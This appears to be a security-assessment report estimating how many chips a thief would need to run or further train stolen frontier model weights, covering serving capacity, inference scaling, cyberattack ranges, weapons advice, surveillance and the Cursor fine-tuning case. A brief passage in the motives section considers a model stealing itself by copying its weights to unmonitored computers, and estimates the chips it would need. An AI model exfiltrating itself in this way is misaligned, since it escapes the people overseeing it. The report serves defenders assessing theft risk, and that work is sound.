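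The share of the day that the chips are busy, *u*, depends on the thief's work. If the copies only help staff who work eight hours a day, the chips are idle for the other sixteen and the average number of copies is a third of the figure in the table. Automated work can use the idle hours. This share is different from a better-known kind of utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a program uses. Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the House select committee on China, puts that at about 10% when a model writes tokens and 30–50% in training (Somala, in *Ban the H20*). Measured throughput already includes this loss, so an assessor who multiplies it by 10% will understate the number of copies tenfold.

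Long contexts have the largest effect on the number of copies. The cache grows with every token a copy reads or writes, and Somala notes that in long tasks it can take up more memory than the weights. DeepSeek-R1 uses a compression method that he says shrinks the cache by more than 90%, to about 70 kilobytes per token. If Mistral Large 4 needs the same amount per token, the cache of an agent with 262,000 tokens, the standard task in Epoch AI's index, takes up about 18 gigabytes. The 230 gigabytes left over on a group of 16 H100s can then hold 12 such agents, and the small actor's six groups can hold about 70, compared with 2,000 short conversations. Without the compression, each group would have room for one agent.

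The thief can recover some of this loss by spreading one set of weights over more chips. If all 100 H100s worked as a single group, the weights would take up 1,050 of their 8,000 gigabytes, and the rest would hold nearly 380 long sessions. This requires fast links between servers, which a thief with rented or scattered chips may lack. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load, and good serving software moves their caches out of the chip's memory while they wait. The thief can therefore have more agents with work in progress than the table shows.

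Even on the best hardware, long sessions limit how fast each copy runs as well as how many copies can run. *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, four of the five systems tested could write 200 tokens per second for each user. In long agent sessions, none of the systems with results reached that speed.

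### Weaker chips and immature software

The H20's extra memory lets it handle more long sessions. The 600 H20s that count as 100 H100-equivalents can form 37 groups of 16. After loading the weights, each group has 486 gigabytes left, enough for 26 long sessions. The small actor could therefore run about 960 sessions, 13 times as many as on H100s, so *q* would be about 13 for this kind of work.

Somala went further, arguing that weak chips in general remain useful for inference. He wrote that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's performance, and that DeepSeek had got 60% of an H100's inference performance from Huawei's Ascend 910C. He based his argument on memory bandwidth, which had improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

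Later measurements don't support his first figure, at least for large mixture-of-experts models. In Nvidia's results, a Hopper chip generated about a fifth as many tokens as a Blackwell Ultra. Independent tests by SemiAnalysis also favored Blackwell but showed a smaller gap in cost. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, gave up to 2.95 times the performance per dollar of an H200, a Hopper chip, on Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. SemiAnalysis also found that Hopper chips could barely serve the newer Kimi K3. Even at half a byte each, that model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than an eight-chip H200 server can hold.

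The gap widens as each copy runs faster. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis results on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, Nvidia's rack-sized Blackwell systems have up to roughly 100 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets tokens very quickly. These racks link 72 chips closely enough to spread one model's experts across all of them, a factor missing from Somala's argument. A thief with old chips would therefore probably do reasonably well at long jobs that can run slowly, and badly at jobs that need fast output.

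Software matters about as much as hardware, and a thief may have much worse software than someone who downloads an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 ran far more slowly on the day of its release than it did a few weeks later. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report a hundredfold improvement in 26 days in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, probably for the setting where the model had been slowest. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own hardware tests, saw better configurations for the same model almost daily. Nvidia reported in April 2026 that, even with a model engineers already knew well, one of its partners had improved within six months to getting up to 2.7 times as many tokens from the same hardware.

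Many companies contributed to these gains because they all wanted to serve the same public model, but only the thief's own team would tune software for a stolen one. If the stolen model's architecture resembles a public model's, the team can reuse most of that work. An unusual design might leave the team with a small fraction of the possible throughput for weeks. Dividing the estimated number of copies by three or more would be reasonable for the first month after a theft.

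### Toby Ord's argument

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of tokens per task. In February 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, described a possible future in which that number grows because developers stop making much larger training runs and rely on inference scaling instead (*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord 2025). If training compute levels off at about GPT-4's level and inference per task rises a hundredfold, a given number of chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Ord adds that one can equally well picture the same number of copies, each working a hundred times more slowly.

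If the three actors in the worked example ran long deliberations instead of short conversations, the small actor's 2,000 copies would complete only as many tasks as 20 copies did before. The middle actor's copies would complete the same number as 1,000 did before, and the large actor's the same number as 10,000.

The thief still has to pay this cost in full. In the earlier example with GPT-4's prices, theft saved 94% of the developer's total cost on a trillion tokens. If the same tasks took 100 trillion tokens, it would save about 13%. Ord concluded that stealing weights would not become more valuable as models improved. It would still save the thief the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year.

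Ord compares inference scaling with training a larger model. As a rule of thumb, he treats each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A hundredfold increase in inference is therefore worth about a 25-fold increase in pre-training. If a developer increased pre-training 25-fold instead, all the improvement would be in the weights, and a thief would get it by stealing them.

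The 1% figure probably overstates the difference, though, because a model with more pre-training compute is usually larger and takes more compute to run. A common rule is that the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model trained with 25 times the compute would have five times the parameters and need about five times as much compute per token. The thief would then do about 5% as many tasks as someone running that larger model.

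His argument also does not affect how many tasks the thief can do relative to the developer. If inference per task rises a hundredfold, it rises for both, so a thief with a tenth of the developer's free chips can still do a tenth as many tasks.

Eight months later Ord published a revised version, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He moved the plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5, added "somewhat" to his claim that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights, and dropped the claim that the value of theft would fall with training costs. He still makes a strong claim about theft, calling stealing weights "much less appealing" and seeing little economic benefit in it for anyone who runs the model at scale.

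The most important addition concerns thieves who do not want to use a model at scale. Someone who needs excellent answers to a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can use a great deal of inference on each. Older or weaker models may then be good enough, so some risks of theft go up. The February version did not include this exception in its discussion of theft, although it noted elsewhere that someone might use very large amounts of inference on a few important tasks.

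### Has training compute levelled off?

Ord's scenario has two parts, flat training compute and rapidly growing inference, and by late 2026 the evidence for them was mixed. Published models have kept getting larger. Mistral went from 675 billion parameters in December 2025 to 1.05 trillion ten months later, and DeepSeek went from 671 billion with R1 to 1.6 trillion with V4 Pro. Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to training compute, but developers would be unlikely to make their models so much larger if they had stopped scaling up training.

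Developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning. In his October version, Ord cited xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training without a clear improvement in performance. He called this support for his scenario inconclusive. Mistral reports a different result. After releasing a preview of Mistral Large 4, it continued reinforcement learning for three more weeks. It says the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41% while the model wrote 30% fewer tokens, and it sees "no signs of saturation". Mistral is promoting its own product, and it measured the earlier score itself. But if the result is right, a thief who took the later version would get a model that is more capable and needs less compute per task.

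The other half of the scenario, that each task takes a very large number of tokens, has held up better. Mistral's comparison of coding agents, based on tests by Artificial Analysis, reports average tokens per task in millions. Mistral Large 4 uses 47% fewer than GLM-5.3, another open-weight model with about the same score, but that is still a very large number for one task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated in December 2025 that tokens per task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years, while models had become about 4,000 times larger.

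In the same essay, Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A thief with a fixed number of chips could therefore do about 25 of the shorter tasks with the computing power needed for one longer task. Ord warned that he had data on few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

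In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI disputed how long such costs last. It was replying to another of Ord's essays, in which he argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so the gains come with a running cost. He also estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much inference. He based this on two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

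Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks need more steps and that users pay for those steps every time, but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI is also sceptical of the 10,000-fold estimate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, there were few data points, and a separate study of a different reinforcement-learning method, at much smaller scale, found more than twice the slope.

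Epoch AI acknowledges that its trend may overstate what small models can do, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, and that there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent. Still, its argument that the burden won't last is convincing for AI users in general, though weaker for a thief. Part of the yearly saving comes from better chips and serving software, which a thief may be able to get. The rest comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer parameters or shorter reasoning. A thief has only the model they stole, so someone with o4-mini's weights doesn't benefit from GPT-5.2's lower token count.

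Ord and Epoch AI both discuss inference when a model is being used, but developers also use inference during training, which can instead make stolen weights more useful to a thief with little compute. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained by having it search many moves ahead, which meant running the model thousands of times, and then training the model to predict the results of its own searches. After many rounds, the trained model could play at a rating of 3,055 without searching, about the level of a professional. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human. Someone who stole the weights but had little compute could have run the professional-level player, because DeepMind had already done the searches used in training. To get superhuman play, they would have needed enough compute to search at every move.

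Ord notes that nobody has yet shown this process working for language models as it did for Go, but it might, so his hundredfold is better treated as a stress test than a forecast. An assessor can divide the number of copies by 100 and check whether the thief's plan still works. If the plan already fails when the number is divided by 10, the judgement depends heavily on how many tokens the task takes, and that deserves more attention than the chip count.

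### Developers with weights but too few chips

Some AI companies, much like the thief, have excellent weights but too few chips, so their experience provides a check on these calculations. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had a surge of new users within days. In early February it stopped letting customers add credit to their API accounts, citing a shortage of server resources, and did not resume for nearly three weeks. It then offered discounts of up to 75% for use during nighttime in China, which moved some demand into hours when its chips were less busy.

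DeepSeek also published figures for one day at the end of that month. On average, it served users with about 1,800 H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. They generated 168 billion tokens that day, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, or about 50 simultaneous copies per chip. For a model of Mistral Large 4's size, the equivalent would be nearly 40, about twice the 20 in the worked example. But conversations typically held only about 5,000 tokens, which allows more copies per chip, and DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at serving models efficiently. The comparison suggests that the table's figures of 2,000, 100,000 and one million copies are cautious but of the right order of magnitude.

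It also shows that a modest number of chips can run one of the world's most popular chatbots. The middle actor has nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for its chatbot that day. DeepSeek owned many more chips than it used for this service and probably needed most of them for research, like the large actor in the example, which keeps 90% of its chips for other work.

Coding agents put much more strain on a developer's chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it lacked the compute to serve its subscribers. In February it raised the subscription's price by at least 30%. Zhipu had the weights, the serving software and the engineers who built the model, so inexperience can't explain the shortage.

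Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, cloud companies in China and abroad could run the model on their own chips, and they took some of the demand when DeepSeek's service was overloaded. A thief who keeps a stolen model secret cannot rely on other companies to serve excess demand in this way.

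## Sorting uses by how much compute they need

The small actor's 2,000 copies are far more than it needs to attack one company's network and far too few to run a chatbot for a whole country. How far stolen weights make up for missing chips therefore depends on what the thief wants to do. A use can be described by the number of tasks, *n*, that the thief has to complete and the chip-hours, *h*, that each task takes. A thief with *E* H100-equivalents running around the clock has 24 × *E* chip-hours a day, so the work takes

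*n* × *h* / (24 × *E*)

days. Some uses pay off when *n* is one or two. Others are worth little unless *n* runs into the millions every day, and a thief with few chips can't get much out of them however good the model is.

### What a thief might want

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, lists the main motives for theft and argues that several of them would gain a thief little.

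One motive is to sell access to the model. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it has too few GPUs and no economies of scale. A thief might have a chance with a model that nobody could buy yet, but Banerjee assumes that the developer would then release its own best model and undercut the thief. He doesn't mention that the thief has no training costs to recover. But the developer has already spent that money, so in a price war it could charge little more than its running costs, which are probably lower than the thief's. Selling access would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious service.

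A thief might instead want to learn how the developer builds its models. This takes hardly any compute, but Banerjee expects it to yield little, since the weights reveal the architecture and not much else. He makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because such a model might repeat trade secrets if asked the right questions. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain much information about how they were trained. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the secrets.

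A thief needs no compute to resell the weights, so their value depends on how many chips the buyer has. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. At the prices sellers in mainland China were asking in late October 2026, $100 million would buy about 900 H200s. That would give a buyer with 5,000 chips only 18% more compute, so it might well prefer the better model. A buyer with 100 chips could increase its stock nearly tenfold, and would probably do better to buy chips and run an open-weight model on them.

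A thief could also publish the weights for ideological reasons, which would take no compute. Anyone could then run the model, so the thief's own chip count would no longer matter. Banerjee considers such a release very unlikely, and thinks states would avoid it because of the diplomatic damage if they were caught.

Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer has not released. His example is a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal the model to speed up its own research. This would take a lot of compute, both to run many copies of the model and to run experiments. If the model didn't speed up research, he thinks the theft might not be worthwhile, because developers would tighten their security afterwards and the thief might get only one chance.

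His remaining motive for a human thief is misuse, for which his examples include mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. In terms of compute, these have little in common. Surveillance involves an enormous number of easy tasks, while a weapons project might need good answers to a few hard questions. (He also considers the possibility that a model might steal itself, by copying its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. It would need chips like any other thief, at least 16 H100s for a model the size of Mistral Large 4.)

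### Attacking computer networks

The best evidence on a use that needs little compute comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and has to take it over without human help.

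In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress when they reached the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that no model tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

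AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI explains that the early version came from an internal checkpoint, a copy saved during development, and that the version Anthropic gave to selected partners was much stronger. A thief who took the early file would have had a model about as good at this work as GPT-5.5, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. After a theft, an assessor should therefore ask which model the thief took and which version of it.

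AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route to success. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are closer to what a thief might get from a copy outside the developer's control than to what a paying customer gets.

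Published costs for these attempts differ widely. Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) put each Mythos attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. Mythos may well cost more to use than Opus, but a gap of nearly 150 times is implausible. Breunig probably charged every token at the output price, although an agent mostly rereads its earlier text, which is far cheaper. The December results fit AISI's figure better. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

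For a thief, the cost has to be in chip-hours. There are three rough ways to convert it, using Mistral Large 4 as a stand-in for the stolen model:

- **By tokens.** An H100 that writes 400 tokens per second would need 69 hours to write 100 million. This counts rereading as writing, which makes it too high, but ignores the memory that long sessions take up, which makes it too low.
- **By time.** The small actor's 100 H100s can hold about 70 long agent sessions, or 1.4 chips for each. A run of 15.4 hours then uses 22 chip-hours and a run of 42.6 hours uses 61. A thief's copies would probably work more slowly than OpenAI's.
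- **By price.** If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, which is an assumption, $85 buys 34 chip-hours, $168 buys 67 and $429 buys about 170. Developers' prices include a profit, but their chips are also better than H100s.

The estimates range from about 20 to 170 chip-hours per attempt. An assessor could cautiously use 200, which leaves some room for a larger model and poorer software. The small actor has 2,400 chip-hours a day, enough for 12 attempts. Even 16 H100s, about the fewest that can comfortably run the model, would allow nearly two attempts a day. If Breunig's figure of $12,500 were right, one attempt would take 5,000 chip-hours, or about two days of the small actor's capacity.

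Failed attempts also use compute. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, proposes measuring the cost per success: the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At 200 chip-hours per attempt, the early Mythos version needs about 670 chip-hours per success and the newer one about 330. A thief with 100 chips could supply either amount in well under a day.

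A small group with stolen weights would therefore have enough compute to attack a network like these, but other obstacles might stop it. AISI's networks were small, and no security team was watching them. In the December test, a configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would still have to get initial access and "avoid or outpace any detection". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

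More chips help only a little against a single target. AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same amount. The large actor has 500 times as many free chips as the small one, which is only about nine doublings, and a thief who already succeeds in most attempts has little left to gain. Extra chips are much more useful for attacking many targets. One attempt on each of 10,000 networks would take two million chip-hours. The small actor would need more than two years to do that, the middle one 17 days and the large one less than two days.

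Harder targets would also take more compute. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. At the same rate as before, a billion tokens would take 2,000 chip-hours, still less than a day of the small actor's capacity. But a single agent might need much longer than a day, because it has to do most of the steps in order.

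### Help with biological weapons

Advice takes even less compute. At 400 tokens per second, one H100 generates nearly 35 million tokens a day, enough to give 3,400 people 10,000 tokens each. Any thief with enough chips to hold the model in memory could therefore use it to advise a weapons project. It is harder to determine how much the advice would help.

The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people and five people. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle, since more than nine in ten failed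 with or without AI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

Developers' own assessments concern more capable users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its judgement is compatible with the trial, because people who already have laboratories and trained staff can act on good advice, while novices often can't. A state programme with few AI chips might therefore gain more from a stolen model than a criminal group with the same number.

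Inference scaling could add to this risk because, as Ord notes, someone with only a few important questions can use a lot of compute on each. He mentions using 100,000 times as much inference compute on a small fraction of tasks, which might raise a model to the level of a much larger one.

How much the extra compute helps depends on the task. Ord expects the largest gains where a computer can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. AISI's results fit this. More tokens kept improving performance on cyber tasks, where an agent can test its work and try again, but on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Laboratory work is probably closer to medicine, because a model can't find out whether an experiment works by thinking longer. Ord's warning therefore applies more strongly to cyber attack than to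 biology.

### Uses that need many copies

Mass surveillance is the clearest case of misuse that needs scale. Suppose a government wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day of each person's messages. If reading a token took as much compute as writing one, the small actor could cover about 350,000 people, the middle actor 17 million and the large actor 170 million. Reading takes less compute, so the real numbers would be several times higher, but they would still grow in proportion to the number of chips. A government could also use a small model, which it wouldn't need to steal, to pick out the messages worth a closer look.

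Serving an economy takes more compute, and how much depends on what people use the model for. DeepSeek's experience shows that a few thousand chips can run a popular chatbot, so the large actor's million copies could answer a whole country's everyday questions. But on H100s it can run only 37,000 long agent sessions at once, or one for every 2,700 office workers in a country with 100 million of them. On H20s with the same total rating, it could run about 490,000, or one for every 200. Neither number of agents would change the country's output much unless the agents did far more work than the people they replaced.

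Commercial competition is harder still, because the thief's rivals are also growing. The large actor's 50,000 free chips are 0.25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A thief selling a commercial service would face the same compute shortage as Zhipu and would also have to persuade customers to trust it.

### Why not use an open-weight model?

For uses that need scale, stealing a model is largely pointless because anyone can legally download a capable one. An open-weight model can be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of a simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices, against $85 with Opus. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, and DeepSeek's model was much worse at the attack. But for sorting messages or answering simple questions, a thief with few chips might get more done with the open-weight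 model.

The objection is weaker for a few hard tasks. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep working on a long task. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them, but they were well short of Mythos Preview, which had finished the whole attack three months earlier. The divide was even sharper in the December test, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors succeeded every time. A slightly weaker model may be useless for uses that depend on passing such a threshold.

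In principle, a user could make up for a weaker model with more inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute needs about 25 times as much inference to match it. An attempt on a network that takes 200 chip-hours with the larger model would then take 5,000, which the small actor could supply in about two days and the middle actor in an hour. If this always worked, almost nobody with only a few hard tasks would need to steal a stronger model.

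But extra inference doesn't always make up for less training. MIRI also finds that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, and that the best performance still takes both training and inference. GLM-5.2 stalled before using all its tokens, so a larger token budget might not have helped.

The strongest reason to doubt the value of theft is that open models keep improving. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated the open model GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was at most seven months old at the time. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. A thief can therefore gain a lot from stealing a model for an attack next month, but may not need to steal one if the attack can wait a year.

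The table applies these estimates to the three actors. It uses H100s, 200 chip-hours for each attempt on a network, and the copy counts worked out earlier for short conversations and long agent sessions.

| Use | Small (100) | Middle (5,000) | Large (50,000 free) | Would an open-weight model do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or publishing the weights | No chips needed | No chips needed | No chips needed | No, anyone can already download it |
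| Looking for trade secrets in the model | Enough | Enough | Enough | No |
| Attempts per day on one simulated company network | 12 | 600 | 6,000 | Not in mid-2026; probably in 2027 |
| One attempt on each of 10,000 networks | Over two years | 17 days | Under two days | Not in mid-2026; probably in 2027 |
| Advice for a weapons project | Enough | Enough | Enough | Unclear; laboratory skill matters more |
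| AI research with an unreleased model | 70 agents at once | 3,700 agents | 37,000 agents | Only without the head start |
| Reading 10,000 tokens a day of each person's messages | 350,000 people | 17 million people | 170 million people | Mostly |
| Public chatbot | 2,000 conversations at once | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Mostly, and commercial hosts can help |

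## Judging whether the thief can train the model further

Besides using the stolen model as it is, a thief can train it further, and the computing power this takes varies enormously. Teaching a model a new document format takes tens of chip-hours, while the extra training that turned one open-weight model into a leading coding model probably took millions.

### From tokens to chip-hours

As a rule of thumb, training costs about six operations per token for every active parameter. Two of the six go into the model's guess at the next token, and four go into working out how to shift the weights. With *A* active parameters and *n* tokens of training text, the compute is

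6 × *A* × *n*

operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Somala's estimate was that training uses 30–50% of that peak, and at 40% a chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Writing tokens uses only about 10% of the peak, so the same number of operations then takes four times as long.

Light fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples for one narrow purpose, such as a company's house style or an unusual programming language. Suppose a thief has 20,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. For a model with Mistral Large 4's 52 billion active parameters, one pass through them takes 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 22 chip-hours. The small actor would finish in a quarter of an hour on its 100 H100s, and could make fifty attempts with different settings in half a day.

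Memory limits the small actor more than time does. Ordinary training stores each weight, its latest correction and two running averages that steady the corrections. At common precisions this takes about 12 bytes per parameter, compared with one byte for running the model, so Mistral Large 4 would need about 12,600 gigabytes, and the small actor has 8,000. It can avoid this problem by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones beside them. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), takes little more memory than inference. It suits small changes better than large ones, which makes it a good fit for light fine-tuning. All three actors can therefore do light fine-tuning, and good training examples may be harder for them to get than the compute.

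### The Cursor test

Open-weight models show what heavier training requires, because anyone may lawfully do to them what a thief would do to a stolen model. The best-documented case is Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users of Cursor's new coding model, Composer 2, spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi and pressed the company until it confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that this was an "authorized commercial partnership", but a thief who sold a product built on stolen weights would risk customers discovering its origin in the same way.

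The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so it is about as large as Mistral Large 4 but takes less computing power to run. Cursor's engineers first continued its pre-training on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, scoring several attempts at each.

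On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, the score rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%. This is the most favorable comparison available, because Cursor built the test from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 for the same kind of work. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, only slightly above the 73.0% Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5.

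Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve now and then. Cursor's engineers checked this by tracking both the average score and the best of several attempts at each task, and both rose throughout training. If that holds in general, a thief with enough compute could train stolen weights to do things the victim's model could not reliably do, at least in one field.

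### What Cursor spent

Cursor has not published the total compute used to train Composer 2, but Lee Robinson, its vice-president for developer education, said that only about a quarter of it came from the base model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, calls this the first public number for a product of this kind. It puts the pre-training run for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, at 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If it was a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴. The true figure is probably higher, because Moonshot trained K2.5 further than K2.

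At the efficiency of training, 9 × 10²⁴ operations take about 6 million chip-hours on H100s. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to write its attempts. If the whole job ran at the efficiency of inference, it would take 25 million chip-hours. The small actor would need at least seven years, the middle one two to seven months, and the large one five days to three weeks. The large actor would probably use fewer chips for longer, because each round of reinforcement learning has to wait for the one before.

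In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it says it built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. According to the newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), 85% of the model's compute was Cursor's own. By the same arithmetic, that is 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as much as for Composer 2. In an X post, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, elie (2026) estimated that Cursor's budget would have been enough to pre-train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which takes 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Both estimates are shaky, and they differ by a factor of about three once the base model is counted in each. The middle actor would need between three months and a little over a year on the lower estimate, and more than a year on the higher one even at the efficiency of training.

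Using another developer's weights saved Cursor about 25% of the compute in one product and perhaps 15% in the next. Those shares are low because Cursor wanted to lead its field and did most of the training itself. A thief who takes a finished frontier model gets the victim's reinforcement learning as well as the pre-training, and may see no need to add more. If the model is unfinished, as it probably was in the Fireworks intrusion, the thief would have to do the remaining training. An assessor should find out which kind of model was taken before estimating how much compute the theft saved.

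A run with a hundredth of Cursor's added compute would take the small actor between four weeks and three and a half months, if LoRA were good enough. But the OpenAI charts that Ord used suggest that a smaller run would also bring smaller gains.

### What chips alone would not buy

Cursor had a lot of help and infrastructure that a thief would lack. Fireworks ran the inference for Cursor's reinforcement learning. Each attempt at a task ran on its own virtual computer with a full set of programming tools, and Cursor already had a system that could manage hundreds of thousands of these in a single cluster. Stealing the weights would not give a thief the tasks, the programs that score the attempts, or the ordinary processors that run the virtual computers.

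The software was also fragile. Cursor's engineers wrote their own low-level code for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and relied on number formats that older chips don't support in hardware. When they used a faster, approximate form of division in one step, training collapsed after roughly a hundred rounds. A thief with no experience of training at this scale would have to discover many such problems, losing compute each time. For reinforcement learning, as opposed to fine-tuning, I think an assessor should at least double the estimated chip-hours to allow for failed runs.

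The inference part of reinforcement learning can run on scattered chips, though the training part still needs a well-connected cluster. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a system in which the chips that generated the model's attempts at tasks sat in separate clusters in the United States and Europe, with no direct link to the chips that did the training. After each round, the training cluster uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model of a trillion parameters. An assessor who counts only the thief's largest data centre will therefore underestimate what the thief can do.

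### Teaching a smaller model

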